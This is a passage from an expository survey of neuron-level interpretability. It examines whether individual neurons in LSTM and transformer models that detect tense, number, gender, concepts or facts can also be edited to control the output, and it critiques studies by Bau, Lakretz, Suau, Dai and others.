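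The tense examples use much larger values. To turn "supported" into the present, the tense neuron is set to 10 in the Arabic model, −20 in the French one and −50 in the Chinese one. The description suggests that the edited number is the LSTM's output h, which normally stays between −1 and 1. If so, the French edit is at least 20 times larger in magnitude than any value the decoder received in training, yet it produces a correct sentence, with "appuie" in place of "a appuyé". In Chinese, which has no present tense, the edit adds an expression for an action in progress, so the translation says that the committee "is supporting" the efforts.

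However, adjusting the neuron's activation doesn't always shift the tense steadily from past to present. In the Spanish example, the unedited model writes the simple past "apoyó". With α at −3 it writes the imperfect "apoyaba", and with α at 0 the present "apoya". Bau and colleagues describe this as a transition from past through imperfect to present. But if the unedited activation lies between −1 and 1, then −3 doesn't lie between that activation and 0. The imperfect appears at an extreme value, where the edit's effect may have little to do with how the model normally represents tense.

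### Are number and gender more distributed than tense?

Bau and colleagues conjecture that they are, and that this makes them harder to control. Suppose, for illustration, that the decoder reads grammatical number along a direction with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons. In ordinary text, a shift of 1 along this direction means a change of 0.1 in each neuron. To get the same shift from five neurons, we would have to change each by 2, which is 20 times as much. Edits of that size disturb whatever else the five neurons do, and could easily produce something like "Gran útil".

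Modifying more neurons did not help, which fits the conjecture poorly. If number were spread over many neurons, editing ten or twenty should work better than editing five. The type of edit may explain the result. Clamping five of 500 neurons loses little other information, but clamping 100 could remove much of what the decoder uses to identify the word it has to translate. Adding µ₂ − µ₁ to each neuron would shift the average just as far without that loss. The published experiments used only clamping, and Bau and colleagues left better ways of controlling several neurons at once to future work.

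Spanish grammar makes gender harder to change than tense, regardless of how the encoder stores them. A verb can change tense by changing its ending, but an inanimate noun has a fixed gender, so the model can only switch gender by choosing another noun. In the examples, the feminine "partes" became the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties, and "cuestiones" became "temas". If a noun has no synonym of the other gender, the edit has to fail or mistranslate. UN documents are full of such nouns, which may partly explain the 21% rate.

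The test also differs from the use Bau and colleagues had in mind. They introduce control with the example of the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he" or "she", and a translation system that made doctors male and nurses female. Such a source sentence doesn't favour either gender, so an edit might work much better there than on "parties", but the experiment didn't include such cases.

Number and gender may also be hard to separate. In the Spanish "interesadas", one ending marks both feminine and plural. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such overlap in two current language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into a few active directions from a large learned set. The directions that matter for singular number and those that matter for masculine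 gender overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical values. They then steered tense, gender and number in translation by clamping directions instead of neurons, reasoning that edits to neurons often affect unrelated concepts.

The formula for α also places number on a scale from singular to plural. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that singular features steer a small transformer less effectively than plural ones. They suggest that the model marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. If the translation models did the same, turning singular into plural should be easier than the reverse. Bau and colleagues give only the best rate for number, so we can't check this from their figures.

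Counting the neurons that detect a property doesn't settle the conjecture either. Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers for many word classes and counted the neurons that made up the top quarter of each classifier's weight. Classes with few members, such as the names of months, needed only a couple of neurons. Nouns, adjectives and verbs, including verbs in the French simple past, needed several dozen. Some of the neurons counted for verbs must detect verbs in general rather than a particular tense. Still, it would be hard to guess from these counts that one neuron could control tense two-thirds of the time.

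### Erasing directions instead of neurons

The fourth ranking in Bau and colleagues' paper allows a direct comparison between neurons and directions. It uses singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *SVCCA* (2017) to compare the representations of two networks.

The method first uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a model's activations vary most. Bau and colleagues kept enough of these directions to cover 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then compares two models that have processed the same words. It finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the models' activations correlate most strongly, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This ranks the directions by how strongly they correlate with their counterparts in the other model.

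SVCCA can detect shared information that MaxCorr partly misses. Suppose one model has a neuron whose value, p, represents grammatical number, and another model has two neurons with the values p + q and p − q, where q is an unrelated quantity that varies as much as p. The first model's neuron correlates at only 0.71 with either neuron in the second. But the sum of those two neurons is 2p, so the direction that weights them equally correlates perfectly with p.

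In the erasure test, Bau and colleagues removed the top directions by projecting every activation vector onto the span of the remaining directions. Removing five directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, about as much as zeroing the top 50 neurons. With 50 directions removed, the model translated poorly. By this measure, the information the decoder relies on is concentrated in a few directions, each of which involves many neurons.

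The comparison isn't quite even, because nobody matched the edits for size. Removing a high-variance direction changes the activation vector more than removing a typical neuron does. Most of the top directions also identify particular words, which helps explain the damage. The second picks out "the", the third conjunctions, and the fourth determiners such as "this" and "those". A decoder without information about which word it is translating will translate badly, whether or not directions store grammar.

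A direction is useful for control if moving along it changes one property of the output and leaves the rest alone. A large drop in BLEU after erasing a direction doesn't show this, because erasure only tests whether the decoder depends on the information along that direction. The directions for position or for "the" would not be useful for control, however important they are.

Better candidates appear further down the list. Bau and colleagues tentatively label the 15th direction a detector of plural nouns and the 17th a detector of singular ones, and they describe the 16th and 19th as detectors of Spanish gender. But they only erased directions and never set one to a chosen value, as they did with neurons, so there are no results to compare with the 37% for number and the 21% for gender.

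## Does a neuron that detects a property also control it?

A neuron detects a property if its value predicts the property. A network uses the neuron for that property if changing the neuron changes predictions that depend on the property. A neuron controls the property if someone can edit it to produce the intended change without changing the rest of the text. Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit by looking for neurons whose values predict a property, and Bau and colleagues found their tense, number and gender neurons the same way. Editing the sentiment unit or the tense neuron changed the output, but editing the number and gender neurons changed it much less often.

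Suppose a network has to continue "The boys near the car" with "greet" or "greets". Three of its neurons, A, B and C, each hold 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. The next layer computes a score, s = 0·A + 1·B + 3·C, and the network writes "greet" if s is positive and "greets" if it is negative. With a plural subject, s is 4. The table shows s after an edit to one neuron.

| Neuron | s with the neuron at 0 | s with the neuron at −1 |
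|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −2 |

A probe would rate all three neurons as perfect detectors. Editing A doesn't change the verb, because the next layer reads grammatical number from B and C. B contributes to the score, but setting it to its singular value leaves the verb plural. To make the verb singular, we would have to push B below −3, which it never reaches in ordinary text. Only C controls the verb, but setting it to zero doesn't change the verb, so an experimenter who zeroed one neuron at a time and counted wrong verbs would conclude that none of the three matters.

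Sajjad and colleagues sort methods for finding neurons by whether they provide causal evidence. Inspecting activations, matching them with labelled text and training probes do not provide it, because they leave the network unchanged. Ablation does, but finding groups of neurons that can compensate for each other requires testing every combination, and 1,300 neurons form 844,350 pairs alone.

### Selective neurons and large probe weights

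An early warning came from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured this by

selectivity = (µ_max − µ_rest) / (µ_max + µ_rest)

where µ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and µ_rest its mean on all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1. They then zeroed one unit at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose on test images.

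In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

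Averaging over all classes may hide some of the damage. If zeroing a unit lowers accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points. Dalvi and colleagues point to later ablation work by Zhou and colleagues, which found that individual units contribute to recognising specific classes. But on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, so averaging doesn't easily explain that result. A more serious limit for our purposes is that Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for the classes a network outputs, which leaves open whether the result extends to features such as sentiment or tense that a language model represents on the way to predicting a word.

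Dalvi and colleagues made a similar comparison in text models. They trained probes for word classes and ranked neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. The training penalty combined L1 and L2 terms so that a probe could keep groups of similar neurons as well as single ones. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the probe was 93.5% accurate. When they zeroed all its inputs except the top-ranked 10%, accuracy fell to 69.8%, compared with 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%. After they retrained the probe, accuracy was 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%, so even the lowest-ranked neurons carried a good deal of information.

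These probes may have partly learned to recognise words. Assigning every word its most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, only 1.9 points below the full probe. A large weight could therefore belong to a neuron that helps identify the word and has little to do with grammar.

Dalvi and colleagues then zeroed neurons in an English–French translation model. Zeroing the probe's top-ranked neurons first hurt translation less than starting with the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting with the bottom of it. So the model used the probe's top-ranked neurons to some extent, but the drop in BLEU doesn't show whether it used them for parts of speech.

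### Information a model contains and information it uses

A better test checks what kind of mistake an edit causes. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ran such a test on multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence and predicts the word at each position. They edited neurons at the words with the attribute in question, then counted how often the predicted word was wrong and how often it was wrong in the intended way. If the edit targets tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts as intended, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not.

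They compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer. "Linear" is the probe ranking of Dalvi and colleagues. "Gaussian" fits bell curves to the activations and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves classification. Their own method, "Probeless", needs no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their mean activations differ between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

The Gaussian method gave the best small sets of neurons for classification, but the methods ranked differently when they were used to choose neurons to edit. The table shows the percentage of words in layer 12 edits that changed as intended, with the number of edited neurons in brackets. Each figure is from the point where editing more neurons stopped helping.

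| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The neuron ranking that was best for detecting an attribute with few neurons was the worst for changing it. Antverg and Belinkov describe this as a difference between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. The two overlap, since every ranking found some neurons that changed the output as intended.

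Part of Probeless's lead may come from how the neurons are edited. The edit adds to each neuron a multiple of the difference between its mean activations for the two classes. Probeless selects the neurons where this difference is largest, so for a given number of neurons it also makes the largest edits. Nobody compared the methods using edits of equal size, and that comparison is needed before concluding that the model relies more on the neurons Probeless selects.

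The kind of edit mattered even more than the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of words changed as intended and 49% changed in total, so about a quarter of the changes were unintended. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of words, none of them as intended. In most cases, zeroing about 400 neurons in that layer had no effect on the output. Researchers who relied on ablation alone would have missed that these 50 neurons can change gender, much as they would have dismissed neuron C.

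However, the edit shifted the top-ranked neuron's activation by eight times the difference between the class means. If the neuron averaged −0.2 for masculine words and 0.3 for feminine ones, the edit would add 4.0 to make a word feminine, pushing its activation far beyond either mean. Smaller multiples did less damage but changed fewer words as intended.

### How much of an effect passes through a neuron?

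One way to avoid such extreme values is to copy a neuron's value from another sentence. Causal mediation analysis uses this edit to measure the neuron's effect. The method comes from the study of treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects the disease. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated the neurons of GPT-2, a family of transformer language models, as mediators of gender bias.

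In their example, the model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To find a neuron's indirect effect, researchers run the sentence about the nurse but set the neuron's value at the word "nurse" to the one it has at "man". To find the direct effect, they run the sentence about the man but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

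Vig and colleagues did this for 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In the small GPT-2 model, the total effect averaged 112.3. They then ranked neurons by their individual indirect effects and copied the top ones together. About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the total effect, and they called the bias "sparse". Of these neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer above them.

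The effect is less concentrated than 4% may sound. The small model has an embedding layer and twelve further layers with 768 neurons each, so 4% is about 400 neurons. Copying the whole embedding layer, 7.7% of the total, would produce the full effect, because it replaces "nurse" with "man" before the model computes anything else. The best set they found is about half that size. For the neutral "they", with "person" as the replacement, the effect was weaker and spread much more evenly over the layers.

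The typical neuron had little effect alone. The neurons' individual effects added up to 4.0, or about 0.0004 each, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects, but some of this gap arises because the measure is a ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would add up to 4.0, yet together they would multiply the ratio by about 50, even with no interaction between them. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias, so this may not explain the entire gap. Either way, changing "she" to "he" with natural values would require editing many neurons at once.

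### Neurons with written explanations

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short description, such as "days of the week", for each of about 300,000 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. If the descriptions were right, one could search them for a concept and edit the matching neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this would work.

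GPT-4 had also scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations and correlating the predictions with the real values. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues first tested detection on a sample of 300 of them. The neurons responded to 64% of the words their descriptions covered, and only 50% of the words they responded to were covered by the descriptions. For example, the neuron for days of the week responded to "Wednesday" and "Independence" but not to "Thursday".

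The high scores were possible because GPT-4 was scored on only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its description reads "2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001".

To test causal effects, Huang and colleagues copied activations between sentences, as Vig and colleagues had done. If a neuron represents years, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Their tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and included unit conversion and naming a country's capital. In each case they edited between 1% and 100% of the neurons. They chose these neurons using GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how strongly they responded to the relevant words and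 not to others.

Choosing neurons to edit by their explanations worked no better than choosing at random, except for numbers, where it helped somewhat. Choosing by activation worked far better, but in the first layer it still took the top 20% of neurons, about 1,280 of 6,400, to get 80% of the effect of editing them all. Huang and colleagues found no task in which editing one neuron changed the answer as predicted.

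The activation ranking, which succeeded, also measures detection. It had the advantage of using activations on the test sentences themselves, but its success shows that neurons that respond reliably to a concept are more likely to affect the answer. Much of the failure therefore came from the explanations, which described the neurons badly.

The test was also hard for single neurons to pass. An edit succeeded only if the model gave the other sentence's exact answer, so a neuron that made 2001 more likely without making it the top choice counted as a failure. Years, cities and verbs have many possible values, which a single number can hardly represent, while sentiment and tense are closer to a choice between two. Radford and colleagues also held their unit at an extreme value for a whole review, whereas Huang and colleagues copied ordinary values within one sentence. The result from Huang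 and colleagues rules out a simple kind of control for the concepts they tried, but it does not rule out control through other edits to a single neuron.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

Interventions have also identified individual units that a network depends on, most clearly for subject–verb agreement in an LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a model trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units each. They zeroed each unit in turn and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

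Two units stood out. Zeroing unit 776 made verb agreement less accurate only with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 made it less accurate only with singular subjects. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Example | Unit zeroed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
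| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |

The model was always right on short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", and zeroing any single unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues showed that units other than the two special ones also carry information about grammatical number. They trained a classifier on the activations at the subject, leaving out the two special units, and applied it to the words that followed. It worked for several words but became consistently wrong at a second noun with a different number, because the remaining units now held the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing ten such units together reduced accuracy on the easier sentences more than zeroing random sets of ten units did.

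Many units detect number at the subject, so a probe trained there would be unlikely to favor units 776 or 988. The model uses all of these units, but for different sentences. Whether a test shows that the model uses a neuron for a property therefore depends on the sentences tested. A test with only short sentences would have missed 776 and 988, the two most important units. A corpus of ordinary sentences would also have missed 988, because removing it had no large effect there.

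The two units use their gates to store the subject's number. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject until the verb. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so the old memory stays almost unchanged and "cars" can't overwrite it. When unit 1150 switches off at the end of the dependency, the gates allow a new number in. The number units also have output weights of opposite sign for singular and plural verbs, so what they store directly favours one form over the other. The main findings held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the model from different random starting points.

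This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe can give, but the experiment did not test whether the units can control generated text. Lakretz and colleagues zeroed the units but did not set them to the value for the opposite number, and they compared probabilities instead of generating text. Since one unit marks singular subjects and the other plural ones, changing "greet" to "greets" would probably require silencing unit 776 and activating unit 988. An edit just after the subject should last until the verb, because unit 1150 holds the forget gates open.

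The mechanism also supports Radford and colleagues' conjecture that LSTM gates favour storing a property in one unit. A transformer has no such gates and can use attention to retrieve the subject's number when it reaches the verb, so it doesn't need a neuron that holds the number across the words in between.

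## Did neuron-level control carry over to transformers?

An edit to a transformer neuron has no memory cell to persist in, but the neuron's weights show what the edit adds to the residual stream. Without the bias terms, the output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ mᵢ·vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the input weight vector of neuron i, f is the activation function, mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and vᵢ is its output vector. Raising the activation by d adds d·vᵢ to the residual stream.

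Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what this does to the next word. The model's last step gives each token w a score, e_w·x, where e_w is a fixed vector for that token. Adding d·vᵢ changes the score by d·(e_w·vᵢ), and softmax turns this into a factor:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp(d·(e_w·vᵢ))

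Suppose e_w·vᵢ is 0.5 for "thanks" and −0.2 for an insult. Raising the neuron's activation by 3 multiplies the weight of "thanks" by about 4.5 and that of the insult by about 0.55, so the probability of "thanks" relative to the insult rises about eightfold. Sorting the vocabulary by e_w·vᵢ shows which words a neuron promotes without running the model.

The lists are often readable. One output vector in GPT-2 favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". When graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT-2 vectors, they assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. But the formula only covers the direct route from the neuron to the scores. Later layers also take the changed stream as input and may strengthen or cancel the edit, so the effect on generated text still has to be measured.

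### Finding expert units

Another way to choose neurons is to start from the texts that activate them. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, did this for 1,641 concepts, defining each by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a similar or larger number that do not. The sentences came from Wikipedia, with one word in each labelled by its dictionary sense, so "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race were separate concepts.

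For every unit, they recorded its highest activation in each sentence and used it as a score for whether the concept was present. They then ranked the units by average precision (AP), the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Suppose a unit's scores put the three sentences about birds in first, second and fourth place. The precision at those places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the AP is their average, about 0.92. A unit that ranks every bird sentence above every other sentence has an AP of 1. Units near the top of the ranking are "expert units" for the concept.

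The search covered the outputs of four linear layers in each transformer block, two in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part. GPT-2 Large has 414,720 of these units, and four-ninths of them are feed-forward neurons as defined by the formula above. These neurons were the best detectors. The layers that contain them had a unit with an AP of at least 0.95 for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the next-best layers, which were in the attention part.

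In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff explained why activating such units should control the text. They started from Bayes' rule, which in this setting goes by the name "product of experts":

p(x|y=c) ∝ p(y=c|x)·p(x)

Here x is a text and y=c means that the text contains concept c. The factor p(x) favours fluent text, and p(y=c|x) favours text with the concept. If a language model gives a continuation about castles a probability of 0.9 and one about sparrows 0.1, and a bird detector gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both products are 0.09, so the two continuations become equally likely. Earlier methods used a separate model for p(y=c|x). Suau and colleagues proposed that the language model already contains this factor in its expert units.

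To raise it, they clamped the top k units to their mean value on sentences with the concept:

zₘ := E[zₘ | concept present], for each of the top k units

The product formula motivates this edit more than it describes it. The clamp doesn't compute the product or protect p(x), and Suau and colleagues expected fluency to collapse if k became too large. The clamp also holds units at higher values than "mean" suggests. Each sentence's score was its highest activation, so the mean is an average of peaks. A bird neuron that normally peaks at the word "sparrow" now stays at that level on "the" and "of" too.

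### From no birds to nothing but birds

The best-known example uses GPT-2 Large with the opening "Once upon a time" and the concept "bird". The number of clamped units sets the strength of the edit.

| Units clamped (k) | Share of all units | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | 0.009% | Valuable treasures and a horse, with no birds |
| 60 | 0.015% | An invasion of house sparrows |
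| 80 | 0.019% | Ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | 0.048% | A few broken phrases, then "bird" over and over |

The sparrows at k = 60 are more interesting than the repetition at k = 200 because the model writes about birds without using the word "bird". But the grammar already breaks down later in the same sentence, so the useful range is narrow, as it was for the grammatical number neuron in Bau and colleagues' translation model. The table has only one continuation for each k, and another sample at k = 40 might have included a bird. Both papers contain the same continuations, but the 2020 paper describes clamping to the median and the 2022 paper to the mean, so someone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

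Control seems to require a good detector. For "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", where the best unit had an AP above 0.99, clamping 60 units introduced the concept while keeping the text mostly readable. For "work", where the best AP was 0.85, the text was already broken at k = 70 and degenerated into repetitions of "work" at k = 100. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the pattern holds.

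Suau and colleagues also clamped units for the two senses of "lead". The metal units produced a passage about nickel, zinc and copper, and the race units produced one about a driver or rider starting at the front. They concluded that control depends on a word's meaning instead of its spelling. But the units may simply detect a topic. The sentences without the concept did not contain "lead" in any sense, so the ranking didn't test whether a unit could tell the two senses apart. A unit that responds to "zinc" and "alloy" would have scored well. A topic detector would still be good enough for many uses, such as generating text about metals.

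Related concepts share many of their best units. In the 2020 paper's results for RoBERTa, another transformer, the top 1% of units for "chair" (the furniture) and the top 1% for "table" have an overlap measure of 0.458, which means the two sets share about 63% of their members. A large edit for chairs would therefore probably produce text about tables too.

### Gender parity with 15 units

The parity experiment measures control much better than the bird example, because it used many prompts and compared the clamp with other methods. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates from Vig and colleagues to make 1,037 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They clamped units for "woman" or "man" in GPT-2 Medium, generated 100 continuations per prompt at each strength, and looked for the parity point, where the model is as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

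The median number of units needed to reach parity was about 15 for "woman" and about 4 for "man", out of roughly 221,000. Vig and colleagues had needed about 400 neurons in a smaller GPT-2, but they copied ordinary activations and aimed for a much larger shift than parity. Prompts with a stronger initial bias needed more units. Of the 16 prompts that needed more than 20 "man" units, 15 were about nurses.

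The comparison included two methods that control a model from outside. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a separate classifier to predict whether the finished text will have an attribute, and multiplies each candidate token's probability by that prediction. PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), uses gradients from a small classifier or a word list to adjust the vectors that attention has stored for earlier tokens. The word-list version is called PPLM-BoW, for "bag of words". The table gives the text's median perplexity at the parity point, measured with the original GPT.

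| Method | Inducing "woman" | Inducing "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

Clamping clearly did the least harm here, but the set-up favoured it. The test counted pronouns, while the word list for FUDGE and PPLM-BoW contained only "woman" or "man", so these methods could affect the pronouns only indirectly, by making the model write the listed word. At its median parity point, FUDGE produced that word with a probability above 0.9, which is likely to make the text repetitive. The expert units came from hundreds of sentences about women or men and could pick up the pronouns too. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that a richer word list might help the other methods. A list of "she" and "her" would have allowed a more direct comparison.

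Clamping also needed little compute. Finding the units for one concept took about 37 seconds on a graphics processor, and generation was 7.3 times faster than with PPLM-BoW. By comparison, FUDGE's classifier had been trained on 10 million generated sentences.

Pronoun parity is a limited goal. The difference between the two probabilities is also zero if the model writes neither pronoun, which happened with PPLM-BoW. Clamping avoided this in the published samples, which refer to nurses as "he" and warriors as "she" in correct sentences. But while the edit balanced the pronouns, the "woman" units also brought in other stereotypes. One warrior wishes to be with her lover, and another wishes to be able to bear children.

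The paper also includes a control that Radford and colleagues' sentiment experiment lacked. For one prompt about a nurse and one about a doctor, Suau and colleagues clamped the top 30 units, then the next 30, and so on, as well as ten random sets of 30. The top 30 had the largest effect on the intended pronoun, and the effect mostly declined further down the ranking, so the choice of units matters, at least for these two prompts. In both cases, however, the effect rose somewhere between the 91st and the 150th unit, which suggests that AP misses some units with a strong effect.

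### Adding a concept is easier than removing it

Suau and colleagues report that setting expert units to zero is not an effective way to remove a concept, though they give no figures. It makes sense that removing a concept is harder than adding one if many units promote the same words. We could make a text mention birds by activating some of the units that promote bird-related words, but to keep birds out we would have to silence nearly all of those units, including the ones with a low AP.

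Geva and colleagues found a related asymmetry in how feed-forward layers affect word choice. In layers where the model's leading candidate for the next token changed, they calculated how much the ten strongest neurons raised or lowered the candidates' scores. In GPT-2, the largest increase for a token that rose to the top averaged 8.5. For tokens that fell from the top, the average change was close to zero, so they mostly lost their place because other tokens' scores rose. If layers work mainly by raising scores, silencing a neuron removes one source of support for a word and leaves the others in place.

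### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied neurons whose removal does matter. They looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" with a blank for the model to fill. The data covered 27,738 facts and 34 kinds of relation, with about nine wordings for each.

They scored each feed-forward neuron with a method called integrated gradients. Let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is z, and let w be its normal activation. The score is

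Attr = w·∫₀¹ P′(α·w) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. In practice, the method raises the activation from 0 to w in 20 steps, measures at each step how sensitive the answer is to the neuron, and averages the results. A slope measured only at w could mislead, because a neuron that has already done its work may have a slope near zero there.

Because only one neuron changes, the integral simplifies to P(w) − P(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the fall in the correct answer's probability when we set the neuron to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.50 normally and 0.30 without the neuron, the score is 0.20. The method therefore selects neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, whereas AP selects them by what they detect.

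For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then kept only those that appeared for most wordings of the same fact, which should filter out neurons that respond to a particular phrasing. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, but they had adjusted the cut-off until the average lay between two and five, so the figure is little evidence of how BERT stores facts. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09.

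Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same interventions on neurons chosen for their high activation each changed the probability by only about 1%. The drop from zeroing is partly expected, because the selection method favoured neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The rise from doubling is better evidence, because the method never tested activations above their normal values.

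These are relative changes. If "Dublin" starts at a probability of 0.60, zeroing lowers it to about 0.43 and doubling raises it to about 0.79, so it may well remain the model's first choice in both cases. The edits change the model's confidence in an answer, which is weaker control than making it give another answer.

To replace an answer, Dai and colleagues changed the output vectors themselves:

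vᵢ := vᵢ − t + 8·t′

where t and t′ are the word vectors of the old answer and the new one. Whenever the neuron is active, it now pushes the model towards the new word. This edits weights instead of activations, but it relies on the same mechanism. With about four neurons per fact, the new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never succeeded. Knowing where to edit therefore made a large difference, even though most edits failed.

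They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero, which has the same effect as clamping those neurons at zero on every text. For places of birth, perplexity on the relevant prompts rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. The model was already very poor at predicting birthplaces, so this was a weak test. For citizenship, which it predicted far better, perplexity rose from 28.0 to 38.3.

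### Grammar neurons found by the same search

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether these neurons store facts in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* If the search finds neurons that specialize in knowledge, it should behave differently on something that isn't a fact. They tested this by running the search on determiner-noun agreement, the grammatical rule that allows "those horses" but not "that horses".

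Neuron-level control worked just as well in transformers. In BERT, the search found the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words not used in the search, including "both" and "several". As in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM, singular and plural had separate units, even though BERT has no gates.

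The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but does not have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues took this as evidence that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together instead of a grammatical rule. They proposed that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" for both facts and grammar, and that these patterns do not constitute knowledge.

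For control, the size of the effect matters more than the name. BERT preferred the correct determiner in all the sentences of the main test before the edit and in 94.8% of them afterwards. The changes in three other tests were smaller. Niu and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues, who tested the same method on facts and found that edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

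The figure for grammar probably understates how much control the neurons allow, because changing "those" to "that" would probably require activating the singular neuron as well as silencing the plural one, as with the two number units in the LSTM. The figures for facts are harder to discount, because those edits were meant to produce a new answer.

An edit can also fail when the prompt is reworded. Niu and colleagues tested ROME, a method that edits feed-forward weights to change a fact. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME does not edit single neurons, but the example shows why success on one prompt is weak evidence that an edit has changed what the model treats as true.

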